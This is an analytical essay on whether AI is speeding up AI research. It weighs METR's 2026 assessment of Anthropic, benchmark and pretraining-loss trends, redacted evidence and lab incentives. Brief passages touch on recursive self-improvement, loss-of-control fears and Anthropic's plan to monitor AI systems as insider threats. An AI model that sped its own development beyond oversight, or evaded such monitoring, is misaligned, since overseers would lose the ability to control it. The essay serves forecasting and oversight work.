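METR responded in November 2026 by adding much longer tasks. The full title of its update includes the words "are getting harder to measure", referring to capabilities (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The new plot still shows exponential growth in some capabilities, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement. For example, Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people when METR had them score philosophical arguments.

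For longer tasks, METR has to estimate how long a person would need, because few people, or none, have finished them. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty about human times through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. Forecasters can therefore trust METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing more than its estimate of how long they are now.

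The measured pace could also be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people. Their completion times would be too short, so recent horizons would look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

### Why an acceleration need not come from AI

In 2024, a new way of training models nearly doubled the pace of capability progress without much help from the models themselves, so forecasters should not assume that AI research assistants caused every acceleration. Anthropic did not release Claude Code until February 2025, and that spring METR's first trial still found that AI slowed experienced developers down. A forecaster who sees another acceleration has to ask how much better AI assistance explains it than another training advance, or more money and staff.

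Conversely, AI could be speeding up development even if the trend looks steady. Greenblatt's estimate for April 2026 is an overall speed-up of 15–20%, which would add less than 3 points to the frontier's yearly rise of 14. That could easily go unnoticed, because Epoch AI's 90% interval for the next record-setting model is more than 7 points wide. If every leading lab doubled its pace, the frontier would gain an extra 7 points in six months, which would be much harder to miss.

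Past progress is also a poor baseline if labs need more and more research to sustain the same pace. AI assistance might then be preventing a slowdown, and the capability trend would look straight. Capability trends alone cannot distinguish this from a case in which AI contributes nothing.

### The jump at Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview prompted most of the debate. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. On the AECI, Anthropic's version of the index, it scored about 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend of 13.6 points a year, which put it about five months ahead of that trend. Claude Opus 4.7 followed nine days later and scored only about 1.0 point above the same trend.

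Some readers took this to mean that Anthropic had made eight months of progress in two. The slopes in the Mythos Preview system card fit that reading if the trend bends at Claude Opus 4.6. The slope then rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.3, so two months at the new rate equal more than eight at the old one. If the trend bends one model earlier, at Claude Opus 4.5, the new slope is 28.8, less than twice the old one. Todd, who had asked whether those months were the start of an AI acceleration, had doubts about the eight-month reading. A slope drawn through two models changes a lot if either of them is unusual.

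Chance is unlikely to explain the whole jump. On Epoch AI's public index, a record-setting model in early April 2026 had about a 5% chance of landing more than 4.6 points above the trend line. If AECI scores scatter about as much, a gap of 5.8 points would be even less likely. But people singled out Mythos Preview because it stood out from many other releases, and a rare result is more likely to appear somewhere among many releases than in any one of them. The gap also depends on the release date, and would have been 3.4 points smaller if Anthropic had announced the same model three months later.

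Anthropic may also have been catching up. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) points out that the industry's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when their pace of improvement also roughly doubled. On this account, each lab sped up once, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning, and Anthropic began later than OpenAI.

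Mythos Preview is not in Epoch AI's public data, but other Claude models are. The last column compares each of those models with Epoch AI's trend line for record-setting models.

| Model | Released | ECI | Points above or below the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | −4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | −2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 155.9 | −3.9 |
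| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 157.7 | −3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | +0.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | −2.1 |

Claude Fable 5 was the first Claude model to hold the record since June 2024. It took Anthropic from about 4 points behind the line to just above it, so a large gain for the company barely moved the frontier. This supports the explanation that Anthropic was catching up. However, catching up explains only why fast progress was possible, since a lab can copy an approach it knows has worked elsewhere. It would no longer explain Anthropic's pace once the company was clearly ahead.

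The table also fits a third explanation, an unusually large training run. From Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.8, scores rose by about 15 points a year, close to Anthropic's pace since early 2024. The big increase came with Claude Fable 5, from a different line of models. According to leaked information, Anthropic had also placed Mythos Preview in a new tier above Opus. If Mythos Preview was a larger model, that would explain why Claude Opus 4.7 stayed near the trend.

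A run about three times the usual size would have been enough to produce the 5.8-point gap, if Anthropic's 13.6 points a year came from effective compute growing 12-fold a year. At that rate, each tenfold increase in effective compute would be worth 12.6 points. Greenblatt speculated that Mythos Preview took about 10²⁷ operations. If that was ten times the usual amount, this rough calculation gives a jump about twice as large as the one Anthropic measured.

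Alternatively, Mythos Preview may have learned some general skill that helps on many benchmarks. Learning to reason at length was one such skill, and it gave models a one-off gain of nearly 5 points in 2024. Early users of Mythos Preview said they could, for the first time, leave a model alone on a task lasting many hours. A model that stays on task and checks its work will do better on many kinds of test. This explanation is hard to separate from the previous one, because larger models may acquire such skills more easily.

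AI-assisted research probably contributed little. Amodei's estimates imply that coding models sped Anthropic up by an average of about 11% over the six months to February 2026, which would have added less than one point to the AECI. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify and concluded that AI had not helped them significantly. Outsiders cannot check this conclusion because Anthropic kept the details confidential, but it is plausible because the models that could have helped to build Mythos Preview were from the previous, weaker generation.

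Forecasts depend heavily on whether a jump repeats. A single gain of 5.8 points brings later milestones about five months closer, while a steeper trend keeps bringing them closer. METR's later estimate that the AECI has risen about twice as fast since October 2025 suggests more than a single jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's data and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fits quite well. On that reading, part of the apparent doubling in the growth rate is a one-off gain.

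### What the scales can bear

All these comparisons treat a one-point gain as the same amount of progress anywhere on the index. Gregory Lewis argued in August 2026 that no such index has a natural unit. Unlike a metre or a kilogram, a capability point has no meaning apart from the things people measure with it.

Whether progress is accelerating depends on the scale used to measure it, even when every scale ranks the models in the same order. For example, three models released a year apart might score 140, 150 and 160 on one scale, which is steady progress. If their time horizons are 30 minutes, 3 hours and 18 hours, progress measured in hours is accelerating fast, because the first year adds 2.5 hours and the second adds 15. On a logarithmic scale, the same time horizons show steady progress, because each year multiplies them by six.

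Epoch AI's method has this problem too, because the spacing of its scores depends on the S-shaped curve it assumes. Someone could stretch the upper half of the scale, reshape the curve to match, and fit the same benchmark results equally well. The frontier would then appear to accelerate even though the models had not changed.

Smoothly stretching the scale can straighten a gradual curve, but it can't remove a sudden bend. If the slope doubles on a particular date, it still doubles there after stretching, because the slopes just before and just after that date change by the same factor. The strongest case for a real acceleration in 2024 is therefore that it was abrupt and coincided with a known change in training. But several smooth curves forecast the data almost as well as Epoch AI's separate lines, so it is uncertain whether the change was abrupt.

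The choice of benchmarks also affects whether progress appears to have accelerated. On Epoch AI's index, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was 2 points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in the December 2025 data, but GPT-5.2 was slightly ahead in the September 2026 data. The results and the fit behind the index had changed, while the models had not. Two points is nearly two months of progress at the current pace, so a shift of that size can matter when the evidence for an acceleration comes from one or two models.

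The same issue is more acute for the AECI because it includes internal benchmarks that outsiders cannot see. If Anthropic's tests favour skills that it trains for, its models will appear to improve faster on the AECI than on the public index. An index made up mostly of tasks that rely heavily on judgement might show slower progress for every lab.

### What the loss curves add

Labs also track a quantity that does not depend on benchmarks. A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen:

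loss = −average of ln(probability given to the token that actually came next).

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and lower is better for both. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's perplexity figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same withheld part of OpenAI's own code. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed that labs use perplexity to compare their models and agree on safety standards.

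Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, the typical probability a model assigns to the correct token had been growing by about 2% a year and is now growing by about 17%.

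The ratio is so large partly because OpenAI's loss had hardly changed before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Averaged over the whole period since 2022, the loss fell by a little over 0.04 a year. Measured against that average, the ratio for 2026 would be three to four instead of seven.

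gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that human work is enough to explain the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that arrived around the time of the break as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then apply those accumulated methods to larger runs in quick succession. If this is right, the loss should go back to falling more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog. AI-assisted research would be more likely to keep it falling fast.

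The data also have technical weaknesses. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens, which can alter the loss per token, and the amount of withheld text was small. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published his company's curve in reply. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the break is less clear, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on METR's analysis. One reason is that Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two labs used different test data, so their loss levels are not directly comparable.

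Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, regards loss as an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for limits on AI. Loss describes a model before reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches it to solve scientific problems, write code and act as an assistant. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. At the frontier's current pace, a 22-point gain takes about a year and a half.

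Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity leaves out advances made after pretraining. This is a serious omission for forecasters. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think it plausible that labs could reach a Superhuman AI Researcher from today's pretrained models through later training alone.

Trends in loss and benchmark scores have diverged twice. In 2024 the Epoch Capabilities Index accelerated while the loss of OpenAI's models stayed nearly flat. In 2026 their loss began to fall quickly, but neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's capability index shows a matching change in trend. As a possible explanation, METR's researchers suggest in a note of 5 December, summarised by Techkoll, that models also differ in how well they use a long output, and that this skill can raise benchmark scores without much change in loss. If so,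 they say, faster gains in pretraining may have coincided with slower gains in that skill, leaving the total pace about the same.

### Dividing the credit

Kaplan also wrote that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years, and that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models have typically been too high. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. One reply there points out that the largest models, such as Mythos, could still have exceeded that figure, so the statement does not rule out a large run as the cause of the April jump.

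Outsiders usually estimate the contribution of methods by judging how much more capable a model is than its predecessor, working out how much of the gain extra compute can explain, and attributing the rest to methods. Suppose that matching a new model with the old methods would take 100 times the compute used to train the old model. Outsiders who think training compute grew 20-fold would attribute a factor of 5 to methods, but if it grew only 5-fold, methods contributed a factor of 20.

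Kaplan's statement does not show that every such estimate was wrong. Outsiders who overestimated both runs by the same factor would still have the growth right, and their division of credit would stand. The error matters if the factor grew over time, for instance because they assumed that Anthropic was scaling up its runs as fast as its chip supply grew. Anthropic has not published the run-by-run figures that would settle this.

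A lab's own calculation can overstate the gain from new methods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that labs estimate how much compute last year's methods would have needed to match this year's model. In his invented example, the new model used 3 × 10²⁵ operations and the old methods would have needed 10²⁶, a gain of about 3.3 times. But some methods work better in larger runs, and at last year's scale the gain would have been 2.5 times. The larger figure includes a benefit that appeared only because the lab also bought more compute. Davidson expects the bias to be small when labs repeat the calculation every few months.

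"Algorithmic progress" also includes improvements in training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The combined gain is about 44-fold, or less than twofold a year, far below the sixfold annual gain that Ho and colleagues estimate. The experiments were tiny by industry standards and left out reinforcement learning, so they are weak evidence about the total gain at a leading lab. But they suggest that data may account for a large share of the progress usually credited to algorithms.

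If better methods account for most progress, AI that makes a lab's researchers faster will speed up progress more than Greenblatt's two-thirds share implies. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, expects capabilities to improve faster as AI takes over more algorithmic research, even without much larger training runs, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). But none of these calculations distinguish more efficient training methods discovered by people from those discovered by models. Finding out how much of the recent gain came from AI requires evidence from inside the lab about how its researchers made their discoveries.

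## METR's 2026 assessment of acceleration at Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026, METR saw evidence of this kind at Anthropic. It concluded on 5 November that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI now accounted for most of the increase. Readers can partly check the first claim, but they mostly have to trust METR's judgement on the second because Anthropic withheld so much of the evidence.

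### What METR could see

Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic, while preparing to sell shares to the public, invited METR to review its internal data and interview its staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

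METR called the access unprecedented. Its list of what Anthropic offered, which Mowshowitz quotes, includes measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute used for each, scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model.

Anthropic could refuse individual requests, though METR got more than it had expected. As Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on scores that Anthropic supplied. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. That division matters less for the pace of progress than for how Anthropic responds to it.

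METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions.

### The measured acceleration

METR's main published evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. dprkay, who redrew METR's chart, puts the newer trend at about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before October 2025.

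Much of the case depends on models that Anthropic has not released. METR dated each model by when most of Anthropic's employees could first use it, to place released and unreleased models on the same timeline. Mowshowitz writes that with released models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise kept its old pace. The newer unreleased models make that hard to believe, because their scores kept climbing steeply after the jump. These models also raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in Anthropic's system card for one of its Haiku models, to 1.9.

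The later part of the chart still has only a few models, and some may not count as separate observations. Two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones, and their scores differ from those of the public models by 1.6 to 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the new rate. dprkay thinks each pair is two versions of the same pretrained model. If that is right, the two unreleased models add little evidence about whether the trend is real.

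The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It does not account for the choice of which models to include or for the assumed distribution of benchmark task difficulty, which is required to set the spacing between the index's scores. When METR varied its assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

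Including models from every developer lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the lower figure may reflect their tuning more than Anthropic's progress.

| Estimate | Pace since the break, relative to the earlier pace |
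|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, with other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with all developers' models | 1.4 |
| dprkay, with a jump at Mythos | 1.63 |
| dprkay, with the slope changing ten weeks after an early Mythos Preview | 1.69 |

All of these estimates are above 1, so the evidence that Anthropic has sped up is much stronger than the evidence that its pace has doubled. The choice of models can also raise the estimate. When dprkay left out the Mythos models, the recent trend was 34.8 points a year, steeper than METR's. The Opus models cannot keep improving at that pace while the Mythos models improve more slowly, because the smaller Opus models would soon overtake the larger Mythos models. dprkay suspects that the Opus models have been catching up by learning from Mythos, and guesses that Anthropic's pace was about 1.5 times the old one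 for much of 2026 and reached twice the old one only recently.

The AECI consists of tasks with clear instructions and gradable answers, so METR limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks". It considers the link to wider abilities uncertain. METR also warns that Anthropic's models are nearing full marks on a growing number of the benchmarks. The score then depends on fewer tests, and one unusual result can move it further.

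METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was likely progressing at about twice its earlier rate, and that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. Mowshowitz writes that they had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR therefore probably did not reach its conclusion just because it expected to.

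### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR is most confident about compute. It saw Anthropic's records of training compute and ruled out faster compute growth as the cause of the acceleration. dprkay points out that this may not rule out one unusually large run, such as the one that may have produced Mythos Preview, since a single run can cause a jump without changing how fast compute grows over the whole period.

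The other possible causes are harder to separate. Of the 11 researchers METR quotes, one said hiring was probably the biggest factor and another put it among the top two. But steady hiring, like steady growth in chips, was already part of the earlier trend, so it can explain an acceleration only if Anthropic began to hire faster or hired better people. A third interviewee favoured a cause other than AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

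Other interviews gave a reason to credit AI. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and that they now tried far more of them. Faster coding could plausibly speed up research in this way, but this account doesn't show how many of the additional experiments were worth running. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

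METR judged that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025, and that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of it, perhaps 80%. METR reached that figure by weighing the evidence rather than calculating it, and called it substantially uncertain.

METR's account of late 2025 is compatible with nostalgebraist's view that Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI's use of reinforcement learning. They disagree about why the faster pace has lasted. OpenAI's pace also roughly doubled and then stayed at its new level, and nobody credited coding agents with starting that. The persistence of a fast trend therefore doesn't show that AI has taken over as the cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that the material Anthropic redacted included METR's reasons for thinking it has. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the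 project and has not seen the unredacted report.

What METR published is compatible with several different speed-ups from AI. Suppose Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without the additional help from AI, the pace would be 1.2 times the old one, so that help makes progress 2 / 1.2, or about 1.67, times as fast as it would otherwise be. If the pace has doubled but AI accounts for half of the increase, the figure is 1.33. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase but the pace is 1.3 times the old one, the figure is 1.23.

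Cotra reasons that methods would have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. If labour and experiments matter equally in finding better methods, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. She then raises her estimate to about ten times, because Anthropic has been using up its easiest ideas faster for several months and now needs more labour to keep the same pace.

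Cotra finds it striking that her estimate is close to what staff report. In informal Slack polls in October, staff voted by emoji on how much the best internal model sped up their own work, and the average answer was about 12 times. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. The agreement is weak support for either number, since Cotra's could be far too high or too low and staff seem to have exaggerated the gain in earlier surveys.

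Greenblatt's formula, which ignores the depletion of ideas, requires an uplift of 5.3 for a doubling. If AI's contribution is 1.67 rather than 2, the required uplift is only 3.5, on top of whatever AI was already adding before October 2025. Kwa's estimate in July was about 2.5. Researcher uplift may have risen substantially between spring and autumn, or AI may have contributed less than METR estimates. The published evidence does not show which explanation is right.

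METR found that Anthropic's models could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on their own, although researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This second finding is limited because it covers only one year, and a bottleneck that has not yet slowed anyone down is easy to miss.

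### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions.

METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The evidence it could not discuss includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could not describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing the redacted information.

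Sam McCandlish, who oversees Anthropic's scaling policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. He conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder for outsiders to check, but said the redacted details had commercial value and might help competitors move faster. Publishing Anthropic's measurements could indeed speed up the whole industry if the company has found out which methods work best. But the same argument applies to almost any good evidence of acceleration, so a policy of withholding such details will tend to hide the most informative ones.

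Outsiders can test Anthropic's released models and refit the trend on METR's chart, as dprkay did within days. But they cannot test the unreleased models or examine the compute records, the reasoning behind the 80% or the analysis of bottlenecks. METR wrote that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Publishing all the evidence might not have settled the matter. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that its private case for acceleration is stronger than its public one. That is a reasonable reading, since METR called the withheld evidence the most informative, but the evidence might still not persuade everyone who saw it.

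### The August risk report

METR had already seen how much the public and private versions of an Anthropic report could differ. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the report Anthropic issued in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was significantly speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

The private version was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures in the private report, METR calculated an implied acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, which are measurements that change before finished models improve. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than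 "less than two".

METR was right about this. Its own analysis, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, could not distinguish 1.97 from 2. The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it would have been equally consistent with a speed-up of 1.3, which a forecaster would treat very differently. Anthropic also had a reason to prefer an estimate below 2, because its policy requires extra safety work for a doubling.

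Anthropic's public account of the causes was close to the one METR later gave. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the August report, which attributes the 2025 speed-up with fair confidence to factors other than AI, but also describes AI models as "a key factor" in keeping the faster trends going.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

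METR had also accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's February report while criticising the evidence for it. Besides the problems with the staff survey, METR complained that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI substantially speeding up research before it could fully automate the work, and asked for more leading indicators. These criticisms are some evidence that METR does not simply endorse what Anthropic tells it, which matters because readers have to take so much of METR's November assessment on trust.

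### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling the risks of more capable models, sets a threshold for automated research that a model can reach in two ways. One is by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic says Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November, does not seem close to that.

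The other is a dramatic acceleration, meaning that Anthropic observes or expects two years of ordinary progress in a single year. The policy compares the pace with both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or compute, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring an even greater acceleration. Anthropic explicitly distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, which would not be enough.

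The day after METR published, Cotra wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed this threshold. She summarised it as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with automation as a plausible cause. METR's central estimates barely meet both conditions.

The result is less clear against the other baseline. If causes besides AI have raised Anthropic's pace to 1.2 times its old level, as METR's central figures imply, then a doubled pace is only about 1.67 times what it would be without the additional help from AI, which falls short of a doubling. The historical baseline is uncertain too. METR says Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. AI was also helping a little by then, so progress without any AI might have been slower still.

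Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its late-September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Mowshowitz. On 26 October, it filed to sell shares to the public in the US and warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In an amendment on 2 November, it added that such a delay had already occurred and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

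On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it told investors in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this determination on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. It also removed a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

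Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. Anthropic now agrees with Cotra that it has met the threshold, but it relied on progress it expects, whereas she relied on progress that METR had measured over the previous year. Anthropic's determination therefore provides little independent evidence that the measured pace had really doubled.

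There is good reason to consider expected acceleration, because benchmark scores lag behind the research. By the time anyone can test a model, its developers have finished the research behind it, so a company that waited for a clear trend in scores would decide on precautions only after the acceleration they were meant for. Anthropic's plans for this stage include recording critical AI development work and using AI to watch for insider threats from both people and AI systems, an approach it calls "eyes on everything". It also plans more ambitious security research and systematic tests of its models' alignment.

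But predictions are harder for outsiders to check than scores. Anthropic has not told investors which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. METR saw some of the company's forecasts during its assessment, but Anthropic redacted them.

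## How much weight a lab's own claims deserve

When Anthropic told investors that it had met its acceleration threshold, it knew far more than they did and had a stake in what they believed. Most evidence about speed-ups inside AI labs comes from sources in this position. Forecasters can't ignore it, because few people outside the labs see the research, but they should ask how likely the lab would have been to make the same claim if it were false.

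### Weighing testimony

The likelihood ratio puts a number on that question. It is the probability of seeing a piece of evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A forecaster multiplies the odds on the claim by this ratio:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio.

The numbers in this example are invented. A forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that AI has doubled a lab's overall pace of progress, which is odds of 0.25. The lab then announces that AI has doubled its pace. Suppose the lab would announce this 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, which raises the odds to 0.375 and the forecaster's probability to only about 27%.

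The lab could be honest in all of those false cases. Staff who overestimate their own productivity would produce the same 60%, so even a forecaster who fully trusts a lab's honesty may have to discount its claims.

Suppose an outside group measures the lab's pace with its own tests and finds that it has doubled. If the group would find a doubling 80% of the time when it is real and 10% of the time when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is 8. That result alone would raise the forecaster's belief in the doubling from 20% to 67%.

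Multiplying the two likelihood ratios gives 12, which raises the forecaster's belief to 75%. This is correct only if the lab and the outsiders make mistakes for unrelated reasons. Suppose the outsiders have to use the lab's records. In half of the cases where a lab wrongly announces a doubling, the records are wrong, and the outsiders find a doubling 80% of the time, as often as they would find a real one. In the other half, the records are sound, and the outsiders wrongly find a doubling 10% of the time. They therefore confirm a false announcement 45% of the time, and their confirmation has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.45, or about 1.8. Together with the announcement, that raises the forecaster's belief to only 40%.

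| Evidence (invented numbers) | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's announcement | 1.5 | 27% |
| A measurement from the outsiders' own tests | 8 | 67% |
| Both, with unrelated errors | 12 | 75% |
| Both, when the outsiders use the lab's records | 2.7 | 40% |

METR's assessment of Anthropic falls between the last two rows. METR chose its own methods and could catch mistakes in Anthropic's reasoning, but it was much less likely to catch mistakes in the scores Anthropic supplied.

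Later analyses of METR's findings are even less independent. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI caused less than half of the acceleration, compared with METR's 80%. If AI makes researchers faster, their employer has a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments, and some of the extra progress then comes from the compute. In Greenblatt's formula, tripling both labour and experimental compute makes algorithmic progress three times as fast, while tripling labour alone makes it only 1.8 times as fast. This is a reason to doubt METR's 80% figure. But Tadepalli takes the size of the acceleration from METR, so a forecaster should not count the two as separate measurements of it.

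Epoch AI's index is more independent than a lab's own claims because it uses benchmark scores for models that anyone can test. Its record score has stayed close to the same trend line since 2024. But any lab can hold the record, so the index could miss a speed-up at a single company that started from behind.

### Reasons to overstate and understate

Investors reward claims of speed. Anthropic has filed an S-1, the registration statement a company files before selling shares to the public in the US. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it as making "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, the core of the company's business plan, and as warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. Anyone who accepts that plan will value Anthropic more highly when they hear that the loop has begun to close.

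Claims of speed also attract recruits and customers. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (March 2026), Chan and colleagues expect companies with strong results on tests of AI research to share them voluntarily for marketing and recruiting, and companies with weak results to withhold them. Labs also sell the tools they credit with speeding up their research, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

People who want AI to slow down also have a reason to stress its speed. In September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to pace itself, partly because, he said, recursive self-improvement had begun across it. *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a Korean account of Anthropic's measurements, reports that 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development. Their employers profit from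 rapid progress, so the statement is more credible than an advertisement. It is still weak evidence for any particular multiplier, because people who already feared rapid progress were the most likely to sign.

Labs also have incentives to understate speed-ups. Reporting a doubling may trigger a lab's own safety rules, as it would under Anthropic's policy, and attract attention from regulators. Revealing how the lab achieved the speed-up could help competitors. Chan and colleagues add that results showing AI outperforming people at research could raise public fears of unemployment or loss of control. They also think researchers might protect their own reputations by understating AI's part in major decisions.

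These incentives may explain why Google's statements in the autumn of 2026 were hard to reconcile. Its safety report found no significant acceleration, while the head of Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the quick succession of new models. Each statement suited its occasion, so neither should change a forecast much. Anthropic said that its eightfold figure for code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. That remark deserves more weight because it weakened the most striking number in Anthropic's own essay, and a company that only wanted to impress readers would have left it out.

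### What talk and silence convey

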